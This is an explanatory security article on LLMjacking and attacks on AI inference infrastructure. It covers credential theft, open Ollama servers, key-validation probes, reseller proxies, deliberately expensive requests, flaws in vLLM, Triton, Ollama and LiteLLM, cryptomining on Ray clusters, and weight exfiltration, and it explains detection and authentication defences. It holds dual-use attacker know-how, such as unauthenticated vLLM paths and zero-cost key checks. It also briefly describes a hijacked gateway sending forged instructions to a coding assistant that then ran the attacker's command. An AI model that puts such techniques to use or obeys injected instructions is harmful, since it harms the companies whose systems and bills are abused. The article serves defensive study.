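A cloud credential is often worth more than an API key, because its holder may be able to create new keys and turn on new services. In several incidents that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in 2026, the victim's AI services were off until the thieves turned them on, according to Help Net Security. A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 got in through a badly configured service account (an account for a program, not a person). TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that the group tried to create more keys and quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges.

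Limited permissions on a stolen credential don't always stop a thief. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* describes a May 2026 case from the security company CrowdStrike in which the stolen credential initially gave no access to the AI models. The attacker obtained temporary credentials, raised their permissions, and completed the provider's access requirements in the administrative console, then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the provider throttled them.

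Gateways can also be vulnerable. Help Net Security reports that one attacker used a flaw in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, to turn ordinary keys into administrator credentials.

A thief with enough permissions can rent GPUs in the victim's name and run any model on them. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes a case from Google's September 2026 threat report. The intruder used a credential that a developer had exposed on GitHub, asked Google Cloud for a higher quota of Nvidia RTX 6000 GPUs, and started several large machines at the victim's expense.

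### Finding an open server

An attacker who finds an open inference server doesn't need a key. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, by default accepts requests only from programs on the same machine. Changing a single setting makes it accept requests from the whole internet, and it has no built-in authentication.

The security company SentinelOne and Censys, which scans the internet and catalogues what it finds, searched for reachable Ollama servers over 293 days. They recorded 7.23 million sightings of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries, according to SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*. A little over 30% of the hosts were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

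The total overstates how much free computing is available at any one time. About 63,000 hosts (36%) appeared only once. About 23,000 (13%) appeared more than 100 times each and made up 76% of all sightings. A group of 5,000 was online 87% of the time on average. Many hosts were on home or telecom networks, where addresses often change, so the scans may have counted some machines more than once. A few of the hosts may have been decoys set up by other researchers.

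Most of these machines are also fairly weak. The most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, usually compressed to four bits each, so the weights take up about 4 to 7 GB and fit on a home graphics card. Such a model can write spam, but a thief who wants the best models still needs a stolen key.

SentinelOne also warns that 48% of the hosts advertise "tool calling", which lets a model ask for a program to be run, and takes this to mean that the hosts can execute code. That is doubtful, because Ollama lists tool calling as a feature of the model, and the caller's own software normally supplies and runs the tools. A stranger can get the model to request a command, but the server doesn't necessarily run it.

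### What decoy servers record

Scanning shows how many servers are open, but not whether anyone abuses them. To find out, researchers set up honeypots, decoy servers that look carelessly configured and record everything visitors do. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a honeypot that Pillar Security ran for 40 days between December 2025 and January 2026, which recorded 35,000 attack sessions. Pillar gives an average of 972 a day, which would fit 36 days instead of 40, a minor discrepancy.

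Bots looked for Ollama on its usual port, 11434, and for servers with an OpenAI-style interface on port 8000, which vLLM uses by default. A machine linked to a reseller called silver.inc then tested what each scan had found, on average two to eight hours later. Pillar traced silver.inc to someone using the name "Hecker", partly because that name appeared in the greeting on its administration page.

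The session count is much weaker evidence of how common LLMjacking is. A single program can open thousands of sessions, and by late January 60% of Pillar's traffic came from a separate campaign aimed at servers that connect AI models to files and databases. GreyNoise, another security company, logged over 91,000 sessions on its decoy between October 2025 and January 2026. In one of the two campaigns it identified, two IP addresses probed the decoy tens of thousands of times, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies*.

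A honeypot can show that strangers will find an open server within hours and what they will try first, but not how many attackers there are, how many real servers they use or how much money the owners lose. It also misses anyone who uses stolen keys on a commercial service, since that traffic never reaches the honeypot.

### Checking that it works

Many stolen keys no longer work, so thieves test them before using or selling them, ideally without attracting attention. The attackers Brucato described asked Claude on Bedrock for an answer of at most −1 tokens, which is impossible. A credential without access to the model would have produced an "access denied" error. Bedrock instead returned an error about the length, so the attackers learned, without using any tokens, that the credential worked and the model was enabled.

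Others send a real request but limit the output to one token, as Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients* describes. At the fictional company's price of $2 per million output tokens, ten thousand one-token answers would cost two cents, plus a little for the prompts.

Open servers require different tests. The visitors to Pillar's decoy tried placeholder keys such as "sk-test-1234", which developers sometimes forget to disable, and asked the server to list its models. GreyNoise's visitors asked how many states there are in the US, a harmless-looking question whose answer can help identify the model behind a gateway.

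The attackers Brucato describes also checked whether the victim was recording prompts. Amazon's normal audit log shows that somebody called a model, but the owner has to turn on separate logging to keep the prompts and answers. The sharing program mentioned in the attackers' script does not accept Amazon keys with this logging turned on, so turning it on may drive away some resellers, although it also leaves the company with a store of sensitive text to protect. The impossible request appears in the audit log as an error, and Brucato gives a Falco rule that detects it by reading that log instead of system calls.

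### Selling the access

A reseller runs a proxy between its customers and the AI provider. The customer pays the reseller, gets an API key and sends prompts to the proxy. The proxy replaces the customer's key with a stolen one, forwards the prompt and returns the answer. If a victim cancels the stolen key, the proxy switches to another. Google calls these services LLM Mixers and has found that the people who run them are often not the ones who break into companies.

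On November 2, 2026, Google published findings from incidents at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day in some cases and reached $1 million at some companies before they cut off the thieves. The thief whose 500,000 calls cost a victim nearly $1 million was supplying stolen keys to a reseller called Jet Night. Those calls averaged about 17 a second and $2 each. At Claude 2's 2024 price, $2 bought 250,000 prompt tokens, so the calls must have been very long, gone to much more expensive models, or both.

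Jet Night charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, while comparable legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250. Google concludes that the service can only make a profit with stolen keys. The low price alone doesn't prove the keys are stolen, because a reseller can get cheap access in other ways, but Google also traced stolen keys to the service. Jet Night has announced several outages on Telegram, which probably happened when victims cancelled their keys.

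Other resellers offer even larger discounts. Cohen and Fogel found silver.inc selling access at 40 to 60% off, Kirk saw discounts of 70 to 90%, and Google's researchers found some as high as 97%, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026). Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks an account. Infor.pl reports that the average price of AI accounts on underground forums more than doubled in 2026, and that company accounts are in much greater demand than personal ones.

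Many resellers leave the provider or a chatbot's owner with the loss instead of stealing from individual customers. Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (2026) describes operators who use up the free credits on one new account after another, or sign up to pay later and make sure the card no longer works when the bill arrives. Others pay up front and then reverse the charge, or send their customers' questions through another company's support chatbot. Kirk found that a service called Poison Claude, with nearly 900 active users, relied on the $100 bonus credits that Amazon gives to new cloud accounts.

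Researchers therefore can't assume that every reseller uses a stolen key. The security company Team Cymru counted more than 80,000 relay servers that help users in China reach American models, according to Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026). The account sellers exploit promotional offers and possibly stolen credentials, but Team Cymru couldn't say in what proportion. Over eight days, 17 of the relays sent 81 GB to Anthropic and received 1.4 GB. Team Cymru couldn't read the traffic but thought the volume might point to automated, large-scale querying. The ratio could also come from coding agents, which resend a long conversation at every step and often get only a short reply.

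### A thief who uses the model directly

Some thieves want the model for their own work. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes an open Ollama server that somebody in India used for about eight and a half hours on June 12, 2026, and again two days later. This person had connected it to a program that scans a computer for weaknesses and tries to break in. The program prompted the model to identify the target's software, match it to known vulnerabilities, write the attack, and search captured files for passwords. It sent its full instructions with every request, so Sysdig, which could see the traffic, captured the design of the whole tool.

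The tool also requested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models by name, none of which Ollama can run. Clark infers that the developer built the tool for paid services and then pointed it at a free server.

There is little evidence that this was an attack on other people. Every target was on a private network, including invented websites the developer set up for practice and addresses that a well-known hacking course uses. Clark acknowledges that the tool may have a legitimate purpose. But the developer was using somebody else's hardware without permission, and a finished version could run against real targets just as cheaply.

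### What the victim sees

A company that rents its models may discover theft through its bill. Kirk describes a software architect who opened a bill in April and found $25,000 of unauthorised usage. Until then, the provider had no particular reason to object, because the key was valid. In the CrowdStrike case, the requests varied in length, model and region, and many seemed to come from the reseller's customers. Thieves can make the pattern harder to follow by creating and deleting accounts in quick succession, which Google calls "burn and rotate". Morin told IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* that a thief who uses two billion tokens a day may cause a visible spike, while one who uses fewer may go unnoticed.

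If a thief used one of the fictional company's API keys, the customer would have an invoice to dispute, but an open server produces no invoice. Clark writes that the owner in the June case would have seen higher load and an open port, but nothing to indicate that the model was planning attacks. The trail from such an attack would also lead investigators to the owner of the server or account, not to the person using it.

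### Requests that are expensive on purpose

Even a customer with a valid account can waste a company's GPUs by sending requests that take as much work as possible. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, calls the problem "unbounded consumption" and ranks it tenth on its 2025 list for applications that use language models. The category covers requests that slow the service for others or run up the owner's costs, as well as model extraction.

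The attacker can paste in a very long document, ask for an exhaustive list, or set the maximum answer length as high as the server allows. vLLM also accepts a setting to ignore the model's end token, so the answer always runs to its limit, and another to request several answers to the same prompt. A gateway can remove these settings, but it can't forbid long documents if customers have a real use for them.

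The fictional company can measure its loss in GPU-seconds, where one GPU-second is one GPU busy for a second. By Erdil's formula, prefill takes 140 billion operations per token. An H100 can do about 1,000 trillion operations a second, so each prompt token takes about 0.14 milliseconds.

The GPU time for decoding is harder to calculate because requests share each step. When the memory is full, each GPU reads its 35 GB of weights and about 32 GB of cached conversations at every step. At 3 TB a second, this takes about 22 milliseconds, or 90 milliseconds of GPU time across all four GPUs. Each new token therefore takes 0.9 milliseconds of GPU time if the memory holds 100 conversations of 4,000 tokens, and 30 milliseconds if it holds three conversations of 128,000 tokens.

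| Request | Prompt tokens | Answer tokens | Prefill, GPU-seconds | Decoding, GPU-seconds | Total, GPU-seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.45 | about 0.9 |
| Long prompt | 127,500 | 500 | 18 | 15 | 33 |
| Long prompt and long answer | 120,000 | 8,000 | 17 | 240 | 257 |

The last request has 32 times as many tokens as the first but takes about 270 times as much GPU time, mostly because a long conversation takes up memory that dozens of other customers could have used. The equation that Krupp and colleagues fitted gives response times of 3.5 seconds for the ordinary request and 72 for the longest. That is only about 20 times as long, because response time measures how long one customer waits and not how many others could have shared the GPUs.

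These rough figures are probably too low, because real GPUs don't reach their peak speed and the simple formula leaves out the extra work that very long prompts need. Reusing cached text would reduce the computation for repeated prompts, but an attacker can avoid that by starting each prompt with different words.

Charging by the token doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the company charges $0.50 per million prompt tokens and $2 per million answer tokens, and pays $2 an hour for a GPU. An ordinary request brings in about 0.28 cents and uses 0.05 cents of GPU time. The longest request brings in 7.6 cents and uses 14 cents of GPU time, so the company loses money on it even when the customer pays in full.

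Three of these requests fill the memory and run for about three minutes. A caller who always keeps three running can therefore take over nearly the whole server by sending less than one new request a minute. This costs the caller about $4 an hour, or nothing if the key is stolen.

An attack meant to increase the victim's bill, which CrowdStrike calls "cost harvesting", is hard to tell from theft, because a reseller with many customers can produce the same bill without caring whether the victim suffers. Business Standard reports that cost harvesting was the most common technique among attacks that cause damage in the year to June 2026. Whatever the motive, a cap on the number of requests does little against a caller who needs only one a minute.

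## Breaking into the inference server to steal weights or mine cryptocurrency

If the software that reads a request has a flaw, an attacker may be able to take over the machine with one request. They can then run programs with the same access as the inference server, which at the fictional company means four GPUs and 140 GB of weights.

### Why a request can run code on the server

Ordinary text carries little risk because vLLM splits it into tokens. Images and video arrive compressed in complicated formats, and the libraries that decode them are mostly written in C or C++. In those languages, a decoder that miscalculates an image's size can write past the end of the memory set aside for it. An attacker who controls the overflowing data can sometimes make the program run commands.

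vLLM had a flaw of this kind before version 0.14.1. A server with a model that accepts video would download the video a caller linked to and decode it with a library that contained such an error. A vLLM error message also revealed a memory address, which made the attack much easier to aim. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the combination critical because a caller without an account could take over the server. Setting an API key in vLLM didn't help. According to OSV's *vLLM has RCE In Video Processing* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, one of vLLM's web addresses processed the video before checking the key. The company's model reads only text, so this flaw would not have affected it.

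Serialized data, which is objects from a program's memory packed into bytes, can be just as dangerous. Python's standard serialization format, pickle, can contain instructions that run during unpacking, so a program should never unpack a pickle from an untrusted source. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* found that vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server all unpacked pickles from the network without checking who had sent them. Developers had copied the code from one project to another, and the SGLang file begins with "Adapted from vLLM". The maintainers of the other three fixed the problem in 2025, but Oligo describes SGLang's fixes as incomplete.

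These pickles normally travel between a server's own processes, so an outsider needs a way to reach that channel. The company's six vLLM processes share one machine, so it has no reason to open the channel to any network. Oligo found thousands of channels open to the public internet that use the same messaging library, ZeroMQ. Some clearly belonged to production inference servers, though other kinds of software also use ZeroMQ.

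Many inference servers run as root, the Linux administrator account, although they rarely need to. An intruder who breaks into one gets the same access. Root inside a container is less powerful than root on the whole machine because the kernel still enforces the container's limits, but it lets an intruder change almost anything in the container and makes other flaws easier to exploit.

### Flaws in Triton, Ollama and LiteLLM

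Nvidia's Triton is an inference server that runs models from many frameworks. Its Python component keeps a private area of memory in which two processes exchange data. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes two mistakes that together exposed this area. An error message could disclose its name, and a feature that lets clients share memory with Triton didn't check whether an area belonged to the client. An attacker without a login could read and alter the private area, and from there take control of the server, steal models, read customers' data or change the models' answers.

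Wiz, a cloud security company, withheld the details of the last step and did not report any real attacks. Nvidia released the fix in version 25.07 on August 4, 2025, 81 days after Wiz reported the problem. Sixteen days after the release, Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) described another flaw in Triton's internal messages. An outsider could combine it with other flaws to run code as root.

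The Ollama flaw CVE-2026-7482 leaks memory but does not let the attacker run code. Ollama stores models in GGUF files, which record the size of each block of weights. Before version 0.17.1, Ollama didn't check this size against the actual data when it converted an uploaded model. If the recorded size was too large, Ollama read past the end of the file's data and copied whatever came next in memory into the new model. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) lists other users' conversations and API keys among the data an attacker could obtain this way. The attacker could then use Ollama's upload feature to send the model, with the stolen data inside, to their own server.

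Cyera estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers are on the internet, well above the 175,108 that SentinelOne and Censys recorded. It also writes that Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default. NIST's *CVE-2026-7482 Detail*, the official US record, contradicts this, though Ollama's official container image is set to do so.

CVE-2026-40217 is a flaw in the LiteLLM gateway. Administrators can write short Python programs, called guardrails, that inspect prompts and answers, for example to remove personal data. LiteLLM's page for testing guardrails ran the code in a sandbox meant to block dangerous operations. The sandbox relied mostly on a list of forbidden words, and an attacker could perform the forbidden operations without using those words. According to OSV's *LiteLLM has a sandbox escape in custom-code guardrail* (2026), the attacker's code then ran in the gateway's own process,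 which runs as root in the default container image.

By default, only administrators can reach the test page, but Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* found that ordinary users could create keys that gave access to administrators' functions, and could even make themselves administrators. LiteLLM 1.83.14, released on April 25, 2026, was the first version to fix all these flaws. The OSV entry lists both 1.83.10 and 1.83.11 as the fixed version, but it covers only the sandbox flaw, so a company that upgraded only to one of those versions would still have had some of the problems with keys.

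Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* reports 569 attempts to use the test page on the company's decoy servers between April 15 and May 24, 2026. Attackers guessed 47 different administrator keys, including the example key from LiteLLM's documentation. On April 15, the day the sandbox fix came out, 520 of the requests only checked whether a guessed key worked and the page ran code. The attempts in May tried to read stored credentials or run commands. The decoys can't show how many real gateways were compromised with the same guesses.

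A gateway holds no weights and usually has no GPUs. An intruder who took over the company's gateway could still read every prompt, send vLLM unlimited requests without anyone counting the tokens, and change the answers. In Obsidian's demonstration, a hijacked gateway sent a forged instruction to a programmer's coding assistant, which then ran the attacker's command on the programmer's computer. Even a fully patched LiteLLM lets administrators start programs on the machine, because some of the tools it connects to run there. Obsidian therefore advises companies to treat a LiteLLM administrator account as access to the machine itself.

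### Getting out of the container

The Nvidia Container Toolkit gives containers access to GPUs. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program as root on the host machine. In versions up to 1.17.7, the helper accepted settings from the container's image, including some that control which code a program loads. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* showed that a tampered image could use these settings to run its own code as root on the host (CVE-2025-23266).

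The helper runs when a container starts, so an attacker who has taken over a running vLLM server can't use the flaw from there. Someone has to start the tampered image, whether or not the machine is reachable from the internet. Cloud providers that run customers' containers on shared GPU machines face the greatest danger, since one customer could reach the others' models and data. The company runs only its own images, so the attacker would have to tamper with one of those or steal a Kubernetes credential that can start pods. The attacker would then control every container on the machine and any monitoring tool installed there.

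### ShadowRay: mining on hijacked clusters

Researchers have demonstrated most of these flaws, but there is little evidence of successful attacks using them. The evidence is better for Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI work across a cluster of connected machines. Ray runs any program submitted through its Jobs API without checking who submitted it. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, says this is intended, since the documentation tells users to keep Ray inside a trusted network. Others consider it a vulnerability, CVE-2023-48022, which MITRE's *ShadowRay* lists as unpatched and disputed. According to Oligo Security's *ShadowRay*, many vulnerability scanners skip disputed entries, so owners often didn't know they were exposed.

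Oligo published that report in March 2024, after finding hundreds of hijacked clusters. The oldest traces of the attacks dated from September 2023. Many clusters ran as root, and most of those Oligo identified already contained cryptocurrency miners or reverse shells (command sessions that a hijacked machine opens to the attacker). The intruders could also read passwords for databases, cloud accounts and OpenAI.

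Oligo valued the machines and computing power that attackers might have taken at almost a billion dollars. The most expensive GPU machine on Amazon's cloud then cost $858,480 a year, so a billion dollars would rent about 1,200 of them for that long. The estimate is based on the price of the hardware, and the attackers surely earned much less.

In November 2025, *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), another Oligo report, described a larger campaign by a different group. By then, more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand, though some were decoys and Oligo confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or hijacked. The attackers submitted a job to an exposed cluster and used Ray's own scheduler to start their program on every machine in it. Hijacked clusters then searched for more victims. GitLab, a code-hosting site, removed the group's account on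 November 5. The group moved to GitHub, which blocked it on November 17, but it returned under a new account within two hours.

The attackers tried to avoid being noticed. They gave the miners names that look like parts of Linux and connected to the mining service over an encrypted connection on port 443, as a web browser would. Their program counted the processors and GPUs in a cluster and requested 60% of them from Ray. In one cluster of more than 1,000 machines, about 60% ran at full load, so the cluster's average load looked much less alarming than the load on any single hijacked machine.

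How much of this mining used GPUs is less clear. Oligo estimates that renting the large cluster would cost over $3 million a year, or about 35 cents an hour per machine. By Oligo's figures, an A100 GPU rents for $3 to $4 an hour, so most of those machines can't have had one. On a different cluster with A100s, Oligo saw 23.9 GB of GPU memory in use while Ray's dashboard showed no GPU activity, and took this as a sign of a hidden miner, but a loaded but idle model would look the same. There is better evidence from the second phase, in which the attackers' program checked for an Nvidia GPU and installed Rigel, a GPU miner.

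Reports also differ on whether the attackers stole models. Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo found a server with access to a 240 GB archive of one company's code, models and datasets. They describe the archive as exposed and write that the attackers could have stolen models. Wiz's *Cryptomining campaign exploiting exposed Ray AI infrastructure* lists proprietary models and datasets among what the group took. Oligo's more cautious description seems safer, since it had examined the hijacked clusters.

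Mining on AI servers has continued since then. Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026) describes a campaign that began in April 2026. Most victims appeared to be running vulnerable versions of LiteLLM, Ollama or similar software. A gateway like LiteLLM doesn't need a GPU, so many of these miners probably ran on CPUs. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks that Microsoft examined, which also involved LiteLLM, stolen credentials and mining.

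An attacker could mine cryptocurrency on the company's server without stopping vLLM. When vLLM is set to use 85% of GPU memory, it leaves about 12 GB free on each GPU, and mining programs often need only a few gigabytes. The owner might notice only slower answers and busy GPUs. Owners who want better figures can use Nvidia's DCGM Exporter, which reads load, memory and power use directly from the GPUs. The exporter also needs protection from outsiders. In Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026), the security company Lava reports that more than 2,000 servers exposed the exporter to the internet, and that hundreds of those also exposed debugging pages that a stranger could use to crash it.

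### How long it takes to copy the weights

The time needed to send a model's weights is

seconds = parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 / bits per second

The company's 140 GB of weights come to 1,120 gigabits. A thief can shorten the transfer by first rounding each parameter to four bits, which takes some computing time and makes the model slightly worse.

| Connection speed | 70 billion parameters, 140 GB | The same model at four bits, 35 GB | 405 billion parameters, 810 GB |
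|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 2 minutes | 28 seconds | 11 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 19 minutes | 5 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 3 hours | 47 minutes | 18 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 31 hours | 8 hours | 7.5 days |

Real transfers take somewhat longer, because connections rarely reach their full speed and the disk may be slower than the network.

At 10 Gbit/s, an alert that takes five minutes to reach somebody comes too late, but such a transfer is very conspicuous. With 100 conversations in progress, the company's server produces about 4,500 tokens a second, or roughly 18 KB of text, so it would take three months to send 140 GB of answers. Streaming each token in its own small message might raise the traffic to about 1 MB a second, but 140 GB would still be more than a day's output.

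A thief who sends the weights out slowly can hide in that traffic. At 10 Mbit/s, the theft would only about double the server's normal output. One of the reverse shells in the 2025 Ray campaign stayed open for 22 hours, long enough to send 140 GB at 14 Mbit/s. That volume might not look odd, but the destination would, because vLLM normally sends its answers only to the gateway. The company can also use Kubernetes to block connections from the vLLM pod to outside addresses, which would force the thief to find another way out.

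### What an intrusion looks like to the kernel

To the kernel, the request that starts a break-in looks like any customer's. The intruder's next steps usually leave the events below.

| Step | Kernel event | When it would be normal on the company's server |
|---|---|---|
| Start a shell, download tool or miner | `clone` creates a process, and `execve` loads a new program into it | When the container starts |
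| Read the weights | `openat` on the weight files, then `read` or `mmap`, which maps a file into memory | When vLLM starts or restarts |
| Contact the attacker or a mining service | `socket` and `connect`, then `write` or `sendto` | Rarely, since the gateway opens the connections to vLLM |
| Use the GPU from a new program | `openat` on a device file such as `/dev/nvidia0`, then `ioctl`, which sends commands to the driver, and `mmap` | When vLLM starts its GPU processes |

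After it starts, a miner can change its displayed name to that of a Linux component, but the `execve` record keeps the path of the program file that the kernel loaded. Oligo also found miners that ran from memory without being written to disk. Starting one as a separate program still requires `execve` or the similar `execveat`.

These events are weaker evidence of a break-in on a Ray cluster, because Ray routinely starts programs that users submit, and those programs read datasets, download packages and open GPUs all day. vLLM is much more predictable, so a new shell on the company's server deserves an immediate look.

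Some attacks skip the steps that are easiest to notice. An attacker whose code runs inside a vLLM process doesn't need to start a new program. If it is one of the four GPU processes, the code can copy its share of the weights back from GPU memory without opening a weight file. Because most GPU work bypasses the kernel, the copying would leave few traces, though the data still has to leave the machine. The Ollama leak also involves no new program, because Ollama itself writes the model file and connects to the attacker's server. It does much the same when an honest user uploads a model.

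## Authentication: deciding who may call the model

Many of the attacks described so far begin with a request that the server should have refused. With common inference servers, operators must do most of the checking of callers themselves.

### What Ollama and vLLM check by default

Ollama has no built-in authentication, so an owner who opens it to a network has to put something in front of it that checks callers. The hosted service at ollama.com requires an API key, and according to Ollama's documentation, those keys never expire.

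vLLM has an option, `--api-key`, and checks nothing until the owner sets it. Even then, the key protects only part of the server. According to vLLM's *Security*, it covers web addresses whose path begins with `/v1`, `/v2`, `/inference` or `/cohere`. In the documentation for version 0.20.0, vLLM listed only `/v1`, so the coverage has grown a little. Most customers' programs use `/v1/chat/completions`, so an owner who tests the key there will think that it works everywhere. These paths stay open without it:

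| Path | What a caller without a key can do |
|---|---|
| `/invocations` | Run the model, exactly as through the protected paths |
| `/pooling`, `/classify`, `/score`, `/rerank`, `/generative_scoring` | Use the model for scoring, sorting and similar tasks, if it supports them |
| `/pause`, `/abort_requests`, `/scale_elastic_ep` | Interrupt the service or throw away requests in progress |
| `/init_weight_transfer_engine`, `/update_weights` | Interfere with the weights of the running model |
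| `/tokenize`, `/load`, `/version` | Split text into tokens, see how busy the server is, and learn which version it runs |

A scanner that requests `/v1/models` from the fictional company's server gets an error, but someone who has read the documentation can send a prompt to `/invocations` and get an answer.

Some settings create more ways to reach vLLM. In development mode, a caller can run arbitrary methods inside vLLM's engine through `/collective_rpc`. The optional gRPC interface uses its own port and has no authentication or encryption. PyTorch, the library vLLM uses to coordinate its GPU processes, can also open a port that accepts connections from any network, even when all the GPUs are in one machine. The company might never notice that port because no customer uses it.

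vLLM therefore advises owners not to rely on the key alone and to put a proxy in front that passes on a short list of paths and rejects everything else. The company's gateway needs only two, `/v1/chat/completions` and `/v1/models`. The gateway also knows which of the 200 customers is calling. vLLM keeps no customer accounts, so it can only tell that a key is valid.

### What a thief gains by copying a credential

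The gateway still has to decide what proof to accept from customers. The choice matters most after a theft.

| Method | What the caller sends | What the service checks | What a thief gains by copying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static API key | The same secret with every request | That the key exists and is still active | Use from anywhere until the key expires or its owner cancels it |
| Short-lived signed credential | A signed identity document, then a temporary credential with each request | The document's signature, origin and expiry, then the credential | Use from anywhere, usually for an hour at most |
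| Mutual TLS | A certificate, proof of holding its private key, and a normal credential | The certificate, the proof and the credential | Nothing, unless the thief has both the private key and the credential |
| Key bound to a network | The secret, from a listed address | The key and the address | Nothing, unless the thief can send from a listed address |
| Credential bound to a device | A temporary credential that the service issues to a genuine copy of an app | The app's proof, then the credential | Use for up to an hour, with no way to renew it |

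Anyone who opens a web page or unpacks a phone app can read a static API key stored in it. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* recommends that a customer's own server hold the key and make the calls.

Providers let customers limit how long a key works. Anthropic's *Authentication* lists presets of 3 hours, 1 day, 7 days and 30 days, as well as custom periods and "Never". Nobody can change the expiry date later. An organisation can set a maximum lifetime for all its keys, and OpenAI also lets administrators enforce a maximum. On Bedrock, a long-term key can last from one day to forever. A sample log entry in AWS's *Securing Amazon Bedrock API keys* shows a key from July 2025 that expires in 2125.

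A key can also keep working after the employee who made it leaves. This is true of Anthropic's older workspace keys, which belong to nobody. Anthropic now ties each new key to a person or a service account, and the key stops working when the organisation removes that owner.

AWS recommends temporary credentials first, short-term keys if those won't work, and long-term keys only for software that can't use either. In its current documentation, AWS goes further and labels long-term keys as suitable for exploration only.

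### Short-lived signed credentials

A program on a cloud platform or in Kubernetes already has an identity that the platform can vouch for. Workload identity federation uses that identity in place of a permanent key. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes the exchange. An administrator first tells Anthropic which identity provider to trust, and writes a rule such as "the program called `worker` in the production cluster may act as this service account". After that, no person has to take part:

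1. The platform gives the program a signed document, called a JSON Web Token or JWT. It names the platform, the program, the intended recipient and an expiry time.
2. The program sends the document to Anthropic, along with the ID of the rule.
3. Anthropic checks the signature against the platform's public keys and compares the contents with the rule.
4. If everything matches, Anthropic returns an access credential. It lasts an hour by default, and the rule can set anything from a minute to a day.
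5. The program sends that credential with each request. Anthropic's software repeats the exchange two minutes before the credential expires.

The platform signs the document with a private key it never shares. If a thief changes the expiry time in a stolen document, the signature becomes invalid and the exchange fails.

The thief can still use a stolen document as it is, for as long as it lasts, and sometimes a little longer. Anthropic limits the access credential to twice the time left on the document. Suppose the thief copies a fresh one-hour document and exchanges it t minutes later. The access then ends, in minutes after the theft, at

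t + min(60, 2 × (60 − t))

The latest possible end is 90 minutes, when t is 30. In OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*, the credential lasts at most an hour and expires no later than the document, so the same thief gets 60 minutes.

Rules that are too broad weaken the scheme. An example in OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* accepts documents from GitHub, which can run a project's code automatically. One condition accepts any document whose subject begins with `repo:my-org/my-repo:`. That condition alone would admit code from every branch of the project, including branches the owners haven't reviewed, so the example also requires the main branch.

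Old API keys can undermine federation too. Anthropic's software looks for an API key before it tries federation, and if it finds one, it uses that key without a warning. A company may believe it has moved to one-hour credentials while its programs still send the permanent key. The move is complete only when someone has deleted that key.

AWS has an older method that doesn't send the secret. The program signs each request with temporary credentials, and AWS checks the signature. A thief who finds a signed request in a log learns very little, but one who can read the program's memory gets the credentials. Short-term Bedrock keys are more convenient but less safe, because the program sends the whole key. They last 12 hours at most and carry all the permissions of the role used to create them, which may extend well beyond Bedrock.

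### Mutual TLS

When a browser opens an HTTPS site, the site proves its identity with a certificate, a signed statement that links a name to a public key. In mutual TLS, the caller does this as well. While connecting, the caller sends its certificate and signs part of the exchange with the matching private key, which never crosses the network. The service checks the signature, the certificate's dates, and whether an authority it trusts issued the certificate.

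OpenAI's *Mutual TLS* describes how to require a client certificate in addition to the usual credential. A customer uploads and activates the certificate of an authority it trusts, and OpenAI then refuses requests that lack a matching client certificate. An API key leaked on GitHub is then useless on its own. But a thief with access to the machine running the program will often find the API key and the client certificate's private key in neighbouring files. Storing the private key in a security chip, which signs without revealing the key, prevents the thief from copying it.

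OpenAI doesn't consult revocation lists, in which certificate authorities publish the certificates they have cancelled. If a thief copies a private key, the customer has to either deactivate the authority, which cuts off every other program that relies on it, or change the filter that decides which names OpenAI accepts. It's easier to issue certificates that last only a day or so. OpenAI checks the certificate and the credential independently, so a thief can combine one program's certificate with an API key stolen from another program in the same project.

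### Keys tied to a network or a device

A service can reject a valid key if the request comes from an unapproved IP address. OpenAI lets customers list up to 50 IP addresses or ranges and rejects requests from anywhere else. A change to the list may need 15 minutes to take effect. This method suits customers whose servers always use the same addresses, but it is awkward for programmers who work from home.

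A `/24` range covers 256 addresses and a `/16` covers 65,536. If a customer lists a cloud provider's whole range, a thief can rent a machine inside it. OpenAI's list applies only to requests for the model, not to signing in on the website, so a thief who uses an infostealer to copy an administrator's session credential could sign in there and edit the list.

For iPhone and Mac apps, Anthropic supports Apple's App Attest, which lets an installed app prove that it is a genuine, unmodified copy. Anthropic then gives the app a credential that lasts an hour and works only for sending messages to Claude, so the developer doesn't have to hide a permanent key in the app. Because someone can still misuse the genuine app, the developer also needs limits on each user.

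### A 90-day key and a one-hour credential

Suppose malware copies a credential from one of the fictional company's customers at a random point in the credential's lifetime. Ninety days is a realistic lifetime. For keys that administer business workspaces, OpenAI's *Managing Admin keys in Admin Console* lists lifetimes of 30, 60 and 90 days, custom periods up to a year, and no expiry.

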